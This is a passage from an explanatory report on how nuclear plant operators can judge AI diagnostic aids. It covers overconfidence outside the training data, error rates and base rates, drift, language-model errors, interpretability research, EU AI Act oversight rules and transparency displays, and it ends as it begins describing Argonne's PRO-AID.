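Suppose a tube breaks inside the steam generator. Reactor coolant leaks in, all the level channels rise, and the controller cuts feedwater below the steam flow. The network had no tube ruptures in its training data and has no output for one. With inputs of 3, 3 and −2, it gives "valve stuck open" 73 percent, which is too low for an alarm. If the leak is worse and every input doubles, the case is further from anything in the training data, but "valve stuck open" rises to 99.6 percent and the operator gets an alarm with the wrong diagnosis.

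This happens because the percentages only compare the available answers with each other. They must add up to 100, and no step in the calculation checks whether the readings resemble the training data. An operator could still catch the mistake, because a valve stuck open lets in more water than leaves as steam, and here the flow meters show less water entering than steam leaving.

Published work describes the same problem in larger networks. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023), which covers signal diagnosis in nuclear plants, notes that networks often assign unknown faults to known classes too confidently. One remedy is to add "unfamiliar" as a possible answer. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) does this with a system called SCOPE, which scores how far a new accident lies from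 the known ones and rejects it as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by scoring known accidents that they kept out of training and choosing a level that only a small, specified share of such accidents should exceed.

SCOPE's guarantee limits how often the system wrongly rejects a familiar accident, assuming that future accidents of that type resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It does not cover how often the system catches unfamiliar accidents. SCOPE scored an AUROC of 0.884 when tested on whole families of accidents withheld from training. This means it would rate an unfamiliar accident as stranger than a familiar one about 88 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The absence of an "unfamiliar" warning is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model is within its range.

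Even when a model doesn't refuse to answer, an input's distance from the training data can help indicate how reliable the answer is. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tested a fast substitute for a detailed accident simulation on 1,100 scenarios. The substitute's errors tended to be larger in scenarios further from its training data, so the developers could use distance to choose which cases to run through the full simulation. A control room crew has no full simulation to turn to, but they could use a similar measure to decide when to rely on their instruments instead of the model.

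In the industrial systems tested in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, rejecting unfamiliar inputs improved overall performance, because most of them came from harmless changes in operation. But the same filter can also reject a real fault, and the faults that a crew most needs help with may be the unfamiliar ones.

The range of the training data includes power levels, seasons, which pumps are running and the condition of the instruments, as well as the types of accident. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists three barriers to using diagnostic models in real plants: unpredictable behavior outside the training data, sensitivity to faulty instruments, and differences between the plant and the simulator that supplied the data. A useful statement of range might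 be "simulator data from 50 to 100 percent power, no startups, never more than one failed sensor". An operator can memorize this and check most of it against the panel.

### What a confidence score can tell an operator

A confidence score is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. Engineers can check this only by comparing many scores with known outcomes, and the result holds only for conditions similar to those checked.

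Even the people who build these systems can read too much into a confidence score. *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power first-second circuit* (2024) describes a display connected to a full-scale simulator. When the researchers simulated a large pipe break, the display identified the affected part of the plant with more than 96 percent confidence, and the paper treats this as a sign that the system diagnoses well. One high score on one fault can't show that, since the tube rupture above led to a wrong answer with a higher score. The paper's test results, which show accuracy between about 96 and 98 percent, are better evidence.

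Even so, a score can be worth displaying. Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024) used data from a physical test bed to identify human errors, and looked for models that were both certain and accurate. They argue that people should consider a model's decision together with its confidence. Cho and Lee offer operators several candidate diagnoses to compare, each with a confidence level. A list of 55, 30 and 15 percent at least makes it obvious that the diagnosis is uncertain, though it doesn't help if the real fault is missing from the list.

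### Error rates by type of event

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between events. In Ohemeng and Sheldon's test, the detector's overall accuracy was 96.6 percent, and it flagged every reading in 14 of 17 types of accident. But it flagged only 92.5 percent of readings for rod insertion and 70.6 percent for load rejection, in which the plant suddenly loses much of its electrical demand. The control system partly compensates for a load rejection, so the readings soon return close to normal. In one simulated load rejection, the readings took about 4,000 seconds to move fully past the alarm threshold. An operator who knew only the overall figure would greatly overestimate how well the detector handles a load rejection.

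Accuracy also depends on timing and on how specific the diagnosis must be. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a network that was 97.1 percent accurate within the first 100 seconds of simulated accidents and 99.88 percent accurate by the end. *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power first-second circuit* reports that one older method in its comparisons correctly identified the general location of a fault 95 percent of the time but the specific fault only 80 percent of the time.

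Some impressive figures are based on very few tests. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) reports accuracy above 96 percent for a network that identifies faults in simulated data. The experiments comparing it with other methods used sets of 10 to 30 samples. With 10 samples, the network found 90 percent of faults on average, but the standard deviation between test rounds was 20 percentage points, which makes the result too uncertain to give operators as an error rate.

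### What "99 percent accurate" means in a control room

Even a well-measured error rate is easy to misread. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy checks, and a fault is present in one check in 1,000. In 100,000 checks, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would indicate real faults.

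| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

There are 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. The chance that an alarm is right is 99 ÷ 1,098, or about 9 percent.

The tool's "99 percent accuracy" is the share of faults for which it raises an alarm. An operator who knows only the figure will probably assume that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real. The operator does need to know how likely an alarm is to be real, but that depends heavily on how rare faults are. Healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all checks the detector gets right, is also a poor guide here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9 percent of these checks.

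The detector is still useful. An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, which is a good reason to look at other instruments. When there is no alarm, a fault is very unlikely. Alarms are also more reliable when the crew already has reason to suspect a fault. If one check in ten finds a fault in such situations, the same detector's alarms are right about 92 percent of the time.

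A second alarm from the same detector is weaker evidence than it seems. If something unusual but harmless caused the first alarm, it will probably still be there a minute later and cause another. An independent instrument is a better check, and operators are already trained to use one.

The number of false alarms also matters for the crew. At one check per minute, this detector would produce about seven in a 12-hour shift. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* notes that too many false alarms contribute to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding properly because so many alarms are meaningless. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will usually miss more faults. If they cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent and the detector still caught 99 percent of faults, an alarm would be right about half the time.

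In published tests, the false-alarm rate is often the less certain of the two numbers. Ohemeng and Sheldon tested their detector on 110,369 accident readings but only 102 normal ones, whereas a plant produces mostly normal readings. Their false-alarm rate of 0.98 percent comes from a single false alarm, and they calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 5.34 percent. In the example above, an alarm would be right 83 percent of the time at the lowest of those rates and 2 percent of the time at the highest. A crew should respond very differently in those two cases, but can't determine from this test which one applies.

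### Drift and retraining

Operators can work out how a conventional controller behaves from its diagram years after installation, as long as nobody has modified it, but a trained model can become less accurate without being modified because the plant has changed around it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two forms of this drift. In data drift, the training data no longer represent the data the plant produces, perhaps because the cooling water is warmer than it was in any training year. In model drift, the model no longer represents the process, as might happen after a utility replaces a pump with one that behaves differently.

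*Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, by Ifeanyi and Coble, shows the effect in real plant data. It covers blocked pump screens in the circulating water system at Hope Creek, a boiling water reactor in New Jersey. This system cools the condenser and is not safety-related. Ifeanyi and Coble tested three anomaly detectors, which all did very well when the training and test data came from the same year. They then tested detectors trained on 2014 data against data from 2018, when the system was running under somewhat different conditions.

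One detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and treats poor reproduction as a sign of trouble. It still recognized most healthy periods but struggled to detect the blocked screens. A simpler statistical method did worst overall. The third detector, another neural network, classified everything correctly, but only after the researchers adjusted its alarm threshold. A plant might not have the confirmed faults from the new period that it would need to make the right adjustment reliably. The 2018 data contained only four faults, so the ranking of the three methods is not very reliable, but the evidence that the detectors got worse is stronger.

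The autoencoder's errors are troubling because operators can easily overlook them. Operators notice when a detector starts raising false alarms, but if it starts missing faults, the plant appears to have fewer faults.

Drift can also appear quickly. The normal data in NPPAD are a single record of about 50 minutes. When Ohemeng and Sheldon trained their detector on the earlier part of this record and tested it on the rest, more than 30 percent of the healthy readings set off false alarms. They blame the changing conditions in the record more than the detector, but in either case the half hour of training data did not represent normal operation well.

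Engineers usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. This can restore accuracy, but the regulators warn that it may also introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to the new examples. The retrained model may have different weak points, so an operator's experience of when to doubt it may be out of date, and operator training programs may need to change too.

With a fixed model, such changes happen only when the utility installs a new version. The operator can know which version is running, and its test results remain valid for the conditions tested. A model that keeps learning in service could behave differently from one week to the next. The regulators point out that even if such a system's performance has been confirmed, that confirmation can quickly become obsolete. An anomaly detector that keeps updating its baseline could also come to treat a slow fault as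 normal. If a pump screen clogs over several months, each week's readings look much like the last, and the detector may never raise an alarm. For operators, these risks are a strong argument for fixed models, even though somebody then has to watch for drift.

### Language models make a different kind of error

A diagnostic network can be wrong only by choosing the wrong item from its list. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the question, any supplied documents and the text so far. It can therefore produce a valve number, setpoint or procedure step that does not exist, in a sentence as fluent as a correct one.

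In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which operators ask a chat interface about the plant's status instead of collecting the readings themselves. They note that users may draw wrong conclusions if they miss an error, and may trust the system less afterwards if they notice it. Retrieval-augmented generation, described earlier for the document assistant at Diablo Canyon, lets the software check an answer against plant documents and may reduce such errors, but Yamani and colleagues caution that the amount of retrieved material can itself obscure the important message.

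Several things operators would learn about a diagnostic network are hard to specify for a language model. People can ask it almost anything, so its training range has no clear limits, and there is no list of events for which to report error rates. Engineers could instead measure errors by type of question, such as requests to find a procedure or to calculate a margin. Many language models also choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even when the model has not changed.

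The operator's check also depends on the tool. Operators check a diagnostic network by comparing its diagnosis with other instruments. They check a document assistant by opening the source passage and confirming that it supports the answer, is the current revision and applies to their unit. Tools that combine the two, such as Argonne's PRO-AID, need both checks, because a language model can give a faulty explanation of a correct diagnosis.

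### Accuracy and explainability

Utilities could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing models that people can read. A decision tree, for example, is a series of learned yes-or-no questions, such as whether the motor current is above a certain value. An operator could follow a small tree much as they would follow a logic diagram. The common objection is that readable models are less accurate.

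In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this with data from circulating water pumps at the Salem plant in New Jersey. They trained six kinds of model to recognize waterbox fouling, in which debris blocks the condenser tubes, and tested them on pumps left out of the training data. They measured recall, the share of real faults that a model finds.

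With equal numbers of healthy and faulty records, the decision tree had a median recall of 0.98 and the neural network 0.97. Making the network larger did not help noticeably. With five healthy records for every faulty one, the network's median recall fell to 0.82 and the tree's to 0.00, because the typical tree labeled every record healthy. Doing so is 83 percent accurate on that mix, so a model can have fairly high accuracy without finding any faults. These medians cover many settings of each model, and a carefully tuned tree might have done better.

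The trade-off between accuracy and explainability depends on the data. It was severe with unbalanced records but nearly disappeared when the researchers balanced them. Real plants have far more than five healthy records for each fault, which favors complex models. But engineers can balance the training data by leaving out some of the healthy records, as Walker and colleagues did. Recall doesn't show whether the resulting tree would raise too many false alarms.

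Other results are also mixed. Stefenon and Yow found that with 30 samples, naive Bayes, a simple method, matched their network's accuracy of 97.8 percent. Ohemeng and Sheldon's plain statistical detector flagged 96.6 percent of accident readings on NPPAD, while a more elaborate method flagged 81.8 percent. But for recognizing unfamiliar accidents, the neural network in SCOPE scored 0.884 and the same kind of statistical distance scored 0.820. Both scores varied enough between runs that the gap may be smaller than it looks. A utility that wants a complex model should therefore have to show that a simpler one does worse on the utility's own data.

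A readable model, such as a decision tree, would give operators back some knowledge of how the component works. They could see which measurements led to an alarm and notice if a question in the tree made no physical sense. They would still need to know the model's training range, its error rates and whether it had drifted, because a decision tree trained on 2014 data can be as out of date in 2018 as a neural network trained on the same data.

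## Teaching operators how the AI works, or when to rely on it

Suppose a utility installs the small steam generator network described above, and an instructor has to write an examination question about it. The instructor could test knowledge of the mechanism by asking which diagnosis the network will rank highest if a feedwater flow meter fails, and why. The instructor could instead test knowledge of the network's limits by asking how far to trust a high-confidence diagnosis during startup, given that the training data contained no startups. An applicant might answer one question well and be unable to answer the other. Training hours are limited, so the utility has to decide which kind of knowledge matters more.

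### The case for knowing the mechanism

The license examination already requires operators to know how conventional control systems work and fail. If AI components were exempt, operators would know least about the newest equipment on the panel. Precedent alone is a weak reason to teach them how AI components work, because the requirement developed around equipment that people could learn. The better reason is that knowing how a system works and fails lets operators reason about failures that no instructor has covered, as they can with the rod control interlocks.

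Operators need that ability most when no procedure covers the situation. In an emergency, US rules let a plant depart from its license conditions if the public needs protection immediately and no adequate action within the license is apparent. At least a senior operator must approve the departure. If an AI component is recommending an action or moving a valve at that moment, the senior operator has to judge whether its behavior still makes sense in a condition its developers may never have considered, and an error rate measured on ordinary faults is little help in making that judgment.

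The senior operator is also accountable for the decision. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that once a machine makes decisions, the human may or may not be responsible for its behavior, which could have profound effects on operator licensing. If operators stay responsible, it seems unfair to judge them on a recommendation whose grounds they couldn't assess. However, people are often accountable for decisions that rely on equipment they can't explain, such as a ship's captain who uses satellite navigation without being able to check the satellites' calculations. To be accountable, operators need to know enough to decide whether to rely on a component, which may or may not include knowing how it works.

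A more practical reason to teach operators how an AI component works is that they check it against other instruments, so they need to know which instruments it already uses. If a diagnosis and the reading that seems to confirm it both come from the same flow meter, their agreement proves very little. Operators can learn a model's inputs however large the model is, because engineers choose them. Operators should know these inputs even if everything else about the model is left to engineers.

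### Models simple enough to learn

One objection is that nobody can learn a large model in this way. According to the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, it is not currently feasible to explain clearly how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Operators can't be examined on how a model works when even its developers don't know.

One reply is that utilities should then buy models that operators can learn. The three regulators partly support this, noting that engineering standards call for technology as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyze how it fails and few failure modes remain unknown. They add that AI could "unnecessarily complicate an otherwise straightforward system". Simple models are sometimes good enough. When the training data were balanced, the decision tree recognized blocked condenser tubes about as well as a neural network. Utilities could also use tools that, like Argonne's,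 diagnose faults from physical models of the equipment.

Utilities could also divide a large AI system into modules, each with a defined function. For the steam generator, one module might look for faulty sensors, another might estimate the true water level, and a third might diagnose the fault. An operator could learn what each module passes to the next and could see, for instance, that a bad level estimate had caused a wrong diagnosis. The inner workings of each module would still be opaque, but the operator would understand the system in roughly the detail that the K/A catalogs expect for rod control. The regulators recommend modules mainly because modules help developers and users isolate errors and trace their causes. They warn that the behavior of large, monolithic models may be difficult to interrogate, explain or diagnose.

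The same decision tree, however, did far worse than the neural network when faults were rarer in the data. A utility that rejects a more accurate model because operators can't learn how it works will miss some faults that the model would have caught. Choosing the simpler model is worthwhile only if operators who understand it catch enough of its mistakes to more than make up for its lower accuracy. For some tasks, such as answering questions in plain language, nobody has a small, readable model.

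### Looking inside a language model

Another reply is that researchers can work out what the internal parts of a large model do. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, they look for the parts that produce a behavior, then change those parts to see whether the behavior changes.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025), a nuclear engineer at Hanyang University in Seoul, tried this on a language model adapted to answer questions about boiling water reactors. Lee started with Gemma-3-1b-it, a small Google model with about a billion weights, or learned numbers. Lee adapted it with LoRA, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents on severe accidents, reactor simulators and plant systems. Lee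 used 80 percent of them to adapt the model and kept the rest for testing.

Lee then measured the average output of each neuron (a single unit, like A or B in the steam generator network) in one of the model's last layers, before and after adaptation. The outputs of six neurons had changed the most, five upward and one downward. Lee "silenced" these neurons by setting their outputs to zero, first one at a time and then all together, and scored the model's answers each time.

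The scores use BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Version of the model | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.027 |
| After adaptation | 0.150 |
| Adapted, neuron 1066 silenced | 0.147 |
| Adapted, neuron 560 silenced | 0.152 |
| Adapted, all six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

Silencing all six neurons at once caused a statistically significant drop, but silencing most of them individually did not. Lee concludes that the model's knowledge of reactors is spread across a circuit of neurons working together, and that experts can trace it to a small, verifiable set of parts.

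The numbers support a more modest conclusion, that the six neurons account for a small part of the improvement. Adaptation raised the score by 0.123, and silencing these neurons lowered it by 0.011, so about 91 percent of the improvement remained. Lee also didn't silence six randomly chosen neurons for comparison, which would have shown whether these six are special.

BLEU is also a poor guide to safety because, as Lee acknowledges, it does not measure whether an answer is true. An answer that said "open the valve" where the reference said "close the valve" would lose few points. Part of the improvement may also come from a change in style, because the adapted model's answers averaged 23 words and the original model's averaged 71.

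Lee also suggests a function for each neuron. For example, Lee calls neuron 176 the "Procedural Logic Neuron" because silencing it led to a nonsensical answer about when to switch from emergency procedures to severe accident guidelines. This is an interesting lead, but an example like this isn't enough to establish what a neuron does in general.

Operators could do very little with this information. Lee proposes a dashboard that would show which groups of neurons are active when the model makes a recommendation, but has not built one. Suppose it showed that neuron 176 was active while the model recommended leaving the emergency procedures. The neuron might be just as active when that recommendation was wrong. To make the display useful, someone would have to record the neuron's activity over many right and wrong answers and work out how often the model is wrong when each pattern appears.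 Operators would then learn those error rates, which are knowledge of the model's limits.

Use by engineers is more plausible. Lee suggests recording a model's normal activity patterns when a utility qualifies it, then watching for departures in service. Lee says the approach still needs testing on other models, sizes and document collections. Interpretability may improve a great deal, but utilities can only train operators with existing tools.

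### The case for knowing the limits

A doctor who uses a rapid test for an infection may know little about the test's chemistry, but does need to know how often it misses an infection, how often it gives a false alarm, and that it misses more cases in the first days of illness. The doctor can then decide whether to start treatment, repeat the test or order a different one.

Similarly, an operator who knows that a diagnostic aid performs poorly on load rejections will not be reassured when it raises no alarm during one. Limits are also easier to teach and examine than mechanisms. Engineers can measure error rates and state them in the same form for a decision tree, a neural network or a product whose vendor keeps its design secret. After a model is retrained, operators would need new error rates but not a new explanation of how it works.

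Partial knowledge of a mechanism can also mislead. An instructor might reasonably tell operators that unit A in the steam generator network "compares the level channels" and leave out its response to the flow meters. Operators who learned only this description might trust the network when they should not.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example of a limit that people could easily overlook. If a vision model is trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building, its performance there is weak evidence of how well it will work in a room containing safety equipment, where conditions are different. The staff who rely on it in the new room need to know where it was trained and tested.

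Research on what users ask for also supports this approach. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 publications for the German Aerospace Center, which wants to develop AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers. It found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, such as its weights, while other users mainly need information about its results and behavior. Those other users include controllers, doctors and spacecraft operators, who know their own field well but have limited knowledge of AI.

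One publication in the review concerned autonomous ships. Developers, engineers and expert users wanted to know about the models and training data. Operators and crew wanted to know the ship's current and planned actions, where AI control ended and human control began, and when to intervene.

The review also found that people accept an AI system more readily if they know its scope, limitations and possible failures beforehand. But accepting a system does not mean they will supervise it well, and users may not know what they would need in a failure they have never experienced. The review is good evidence of what people want to know, but weaker evidence of what would help them catch a mistake.

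Aviation regulators have faced similar questions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as quoted by Theis and colleagues, defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable and relevant information" on how an AI application reaches its results. "How" suggests explaining the mechanism, but "relevant" could allow pilots to be told much less than engineers. The definition doesn't set a training requirement, so it doesn't clearly commit EASA to teaching either how the AI works or when to rely on it.

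### The EU's oversight rules

The European Union has come close to making knowledge of limits a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that brings extra duties. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

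- understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

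None of these five duties requires anyone to know how the model calculates its output. The duty on interpretation comes closest, since it refers to the available "interpretation tools and methods". The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a controller that moves valves would presumably call for more than a program that searches documents.

The requirement to stop an AI component safely is difficult to meet in a reactor. If an operator switches off a learned feedwater controller, the steam generator still needs water, so a person or another controller must take over at once. Even operators who fully understand the AI's limits need enough plant knowledge to control the water level by hand.

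Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, which here would be the utility, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act does not prescribe a syllabus or an examination. Licensed or authorized operators already have far more training than most people who oversee AI, but their courses don't cover the limits of a particular model. Authority matters too, because an operator who doubts the AI should not have to ask a manager's permission to override it.

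Awareness of automation bias may be the weakest item on the list. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and finds that the awareness duty would be hard to enforce. A crew might pass a lesson on automation bias and still stop checking a tool that has been right for a year, especially on a busy shift, because the lesson doesn't give them more time to check.

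### Whether the rules reach a nuclear plant

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against harm to people or property, so systems that only inform, support or optimize do not count. A government must also have identified the organization using the system as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

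The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* confirms that electricity producers can be critical entities, but the case of nuclear plants is less certain. The preamble to the directive suggests that electricity generation can include a nuclear plant's transmission equipment but not its specifically nuclear parts, which other treaties and laws cover. On that reading, the category might include AI connected to the generator but not AI connected to the reactor.

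If the category extends to the whole plant, the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guide give some idea of what would count. None is about nuclear power, so the results below are inferences.

| AI in a nuclear plant | Closest example from the Commission | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that guard the site fence | Surveillance that protects the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | High-risk |
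| Detector that helps the crew decide whether to shut down | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid shutdown procedures | High-risk |
| Detector that gives early warnings alongside other safeguards | Warnings of likely incidents sent to a grid control center | Not high-risk |
| Monitoring of pump wear | Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | Not high-risk |
| Document assistant | Help with a technical guide for network maintenance | Not high-risk |
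| Learned feedwater controller | None close | Depends on its protective role and its backups |

The draft classes anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions on shutdown, but not if a human operator checks its results. Most diagnostic aids in a control room would fit both descriptions, so the boundary is unclear. The Commission reasons correctly that a false warning to a grid control center does not itself cause an outage, but a missed fault or a wrong diagnosis could lead a reactor crew to do the wrong thing.

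Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Nuclear plants have separate protection systems for this purpose, so much of their AI could fall outside the high-risk category. That makes some sense, because an AI failure matters less if another system prevents the harm, but it also means the Act's oversight rules may apply least in the plants with the most safeguards. AI in a nuclear plant could count as high-risk, but most tools utilities use now probably would not.

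The Commission's guidelines are not final. It published the draft in May, and the Florence School expected the finished version by the end of 2026. The school also notes that an amendment with a new definition of "safety component" took effect on July 27, 2026, after the draft came out.

The same amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws has until August 2, 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management for AI providers.

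Systems already in use on December 2, 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. A private utility that installed a diagnostic network in mid-2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14 for it, although retraining the network might count as a significant design change.

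### Failures nobody has cataloged

The main objection to relying on knowledge of limits is that engineers know a model's limits only for the conditions they have tested, and serious accidents tend to involve conditions that nobody thought to test. The error rates for diagnostic networks come from accidents that somebody chose to simulate. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say it is currently uncertain how to identify an AI's limitations or faults reliably. Even good figures may be hard to use. Theis and colleagues cite work suggesting that most people struggle with uncertain information.

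Supporters can reply that operators don't need an error rate for every situation if they know the range of conditions the AI was trained on, treat it as unproven outside that range, and fall back there on their instruments and plant knowledge. Doctors do much the same with a test validated only on adults when the patient is a newborn. This works well if the operator can see that the plant is outside the range, as during a startup, but less well for a failure that nobody foresaw, because the panel may look normal apart from the AI's confident answer.

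The steam generator network shows the difference. Suppose the reactor is at full power and the feedwater flow meter fails, so it reads far above the actual flow. The level readings are still normal, which gives the network inputs of 0, 0 and 4. It reports "valve stuck open" with 95 percent confidence, and the operator gets an alarm. The diagnosis is wrong, and the network could not have given the right one because it has no output for a failed flow meter.

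An operator who knew the mechanism could have predicted this, even if nobody had tested it. The flow difference pushes the network strongly toward "valve stuck open", and nothing in the network checks whether the flow meter is working, so this operator would suspect the meter straight away. If the engineers had never tested a failed flow meter, an operator who knew only the limits would have no such warning, because the plant is at full power, apparently within the training range, and the network's confidence is high.

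Either operator could still find the mistake from what they know about the plant. If the valve were stuck open, the water level would soon rise, but it doesn't. But the operator who knew only the limits would have to doubt the alarm before looking for that evidence, perhaps while several other alarms were sounding.

The two views differ on failures like this one, which nobody has cataloged. Supporters of teaching mechanism expect the operator to work out what the AI will do, while supporters of teaching limits expect the operator to notice that the AI's output doesn't match what the plant is doing. Under either approach, operators learn to discount the AI's answer when their course has covered the error, and to use other instruments when a condition is plainly outside the AI's training range.

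Research on explanations doesn't clearly support either approach. Theis and colleagues cite findings that information about causes helps people make decisions in unfamiliar situations, but can make people with experience in a field less confident and less accurate. Both findings might apply to operators, who are experienced but would need the information in an unfamiliar situation.

The three regulators' paper also supports both views. It praises circuits that operators can memorize and calls for an understanding of how an AI system may fail, which favors teaching operators how the AI works. But it also recommends training in identifying AI failures and attention to the conditions in which a model was trained, both of which favor teaching the AI's limits.

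How well an operator can predict a model's errors depends heavily on the model's size. An operator can predict the flow meter error because the network has only 17 learned numbers. With 5,768 numbers, the operator might know from the engineers' tests that the flow meters usually have a strong influence, but couldn't be sure that they would in a new combination of readings. With a language model, even knowing which readings usually have a strong influence would be difficult. Knowing how the model works therefore helps with uncataloged failures only if the utility has chosen a model that people can learn. This is a better argument for choosing such models than for teaching operators the workings of whatever a vendor delivers. With any other model, the crew's main protection against an uncataloged failure is its plant knowledge and enough time to use it.

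## Letting displays and explanations supply the knowledge

When the flow meter failed in the last example, the steam generator network wrongly reported a stuck valve. If the alarm had also said, "This diagnosis depends almost entirely on the flow readings," the operator could have suspected the meter without having studied the network. Supporters of this approach want displays and explanations to provide such facts when operators need them, so that operators have less to learn beforehand and remember.

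*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes three depths at which operators might understand future automation. Full comprehension means knowing its inner workings, while minimal comprehension means the automation runs invisibly in the background. Between these is "attainable comprehension", in which operators get the means to build a simplified rationale for what an opaque system has done. The researchers think this middle level may be worth developing because the smartest automation so far has been hard for anybody to understand.

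Their main example of hidden automation going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed that the software would work reliably in the background, and left it out of the flight crew's manual and transition training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots tried to counteract it without being able to see what it was doing.

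Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that displays should show everything. Stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. In a 2009 experiment in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, showing operators more about the automation overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks.

### What a display can show

A basic transparency display shows what an automatic system is doing, why, and what it will do next. For a conventional feedwater controller, it might read "closing valve to 45 percent; level 3 percent above target; expect target level in 2 minutes". In *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen use the term "automation awareness" for what operators gain from such information. They argue that it should show in operators' ability to act on the automation when a situation requires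 it.

Explaining why a trained model produced a given output is the difficult part, because it has no written rule for the display to show. Designers have to offer some other kind of reason.

Explanations often use contribution scores, which estimate how much each sensor influenced an output. One simple method resets an input to its normal value and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Here are the results for the steam generator network in two cases.

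| | Valve really stuck open | Flow meter reads too high |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: controlling channel, other channels, flow difference | 1, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Confidence in "valve stuck open" | 99.6 percent | 95 percent |
| Fall when the flow difference goes back to normal | 70 points | 88 points |
| Fall when the other level channels go back to normal | 2 points | 0 points |
| Fall when the controlling channel goes back to normal | 1 point | 0 points |

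The scores are accurate in both cases. They show that the flow readings drive the diagnosis, which might prompt an operator to ask whether the flow meters are working. But the scores look much the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. To tell the two cases apart, the operator still has to check the water level.

Models with many sensors often need a more elaborate method, such as Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the current readings, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The display shows each sensor's weight in that formula as a bar. The formula only approximates the model, and *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) warns that small changes in the inputs can change the explanation dramatically. An operator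 might see the main reason for a diagnosis change from one minute to the next, even though nothing important had changed in the plant.

Displays can also show how uncertain a model is, usually as a confidence score. Experiments have found mixed effects on users. Australia's DST Group, a defense research agency, reviewed one study in which trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and another in which showing the system's reasoning raised trust but adding its uncertainty did not. Usability ratings were higher with uncertainty information in one experiment and lower in another.

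The newest method is to explain the diagnosis in ordinary language, often with a chat window for follow-up questions. A language model can write a plausible explanation of nearly anything, so developers have to base its explanation on whatever produced the diagnosis.

### PRO-AID: a physics-based diagnosis in words

Argonne's PRO-AID diagnoses faults from physics instead of learned patterns, which makes it easier for displays and explanations to supply the knowledge operators need. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes the method.

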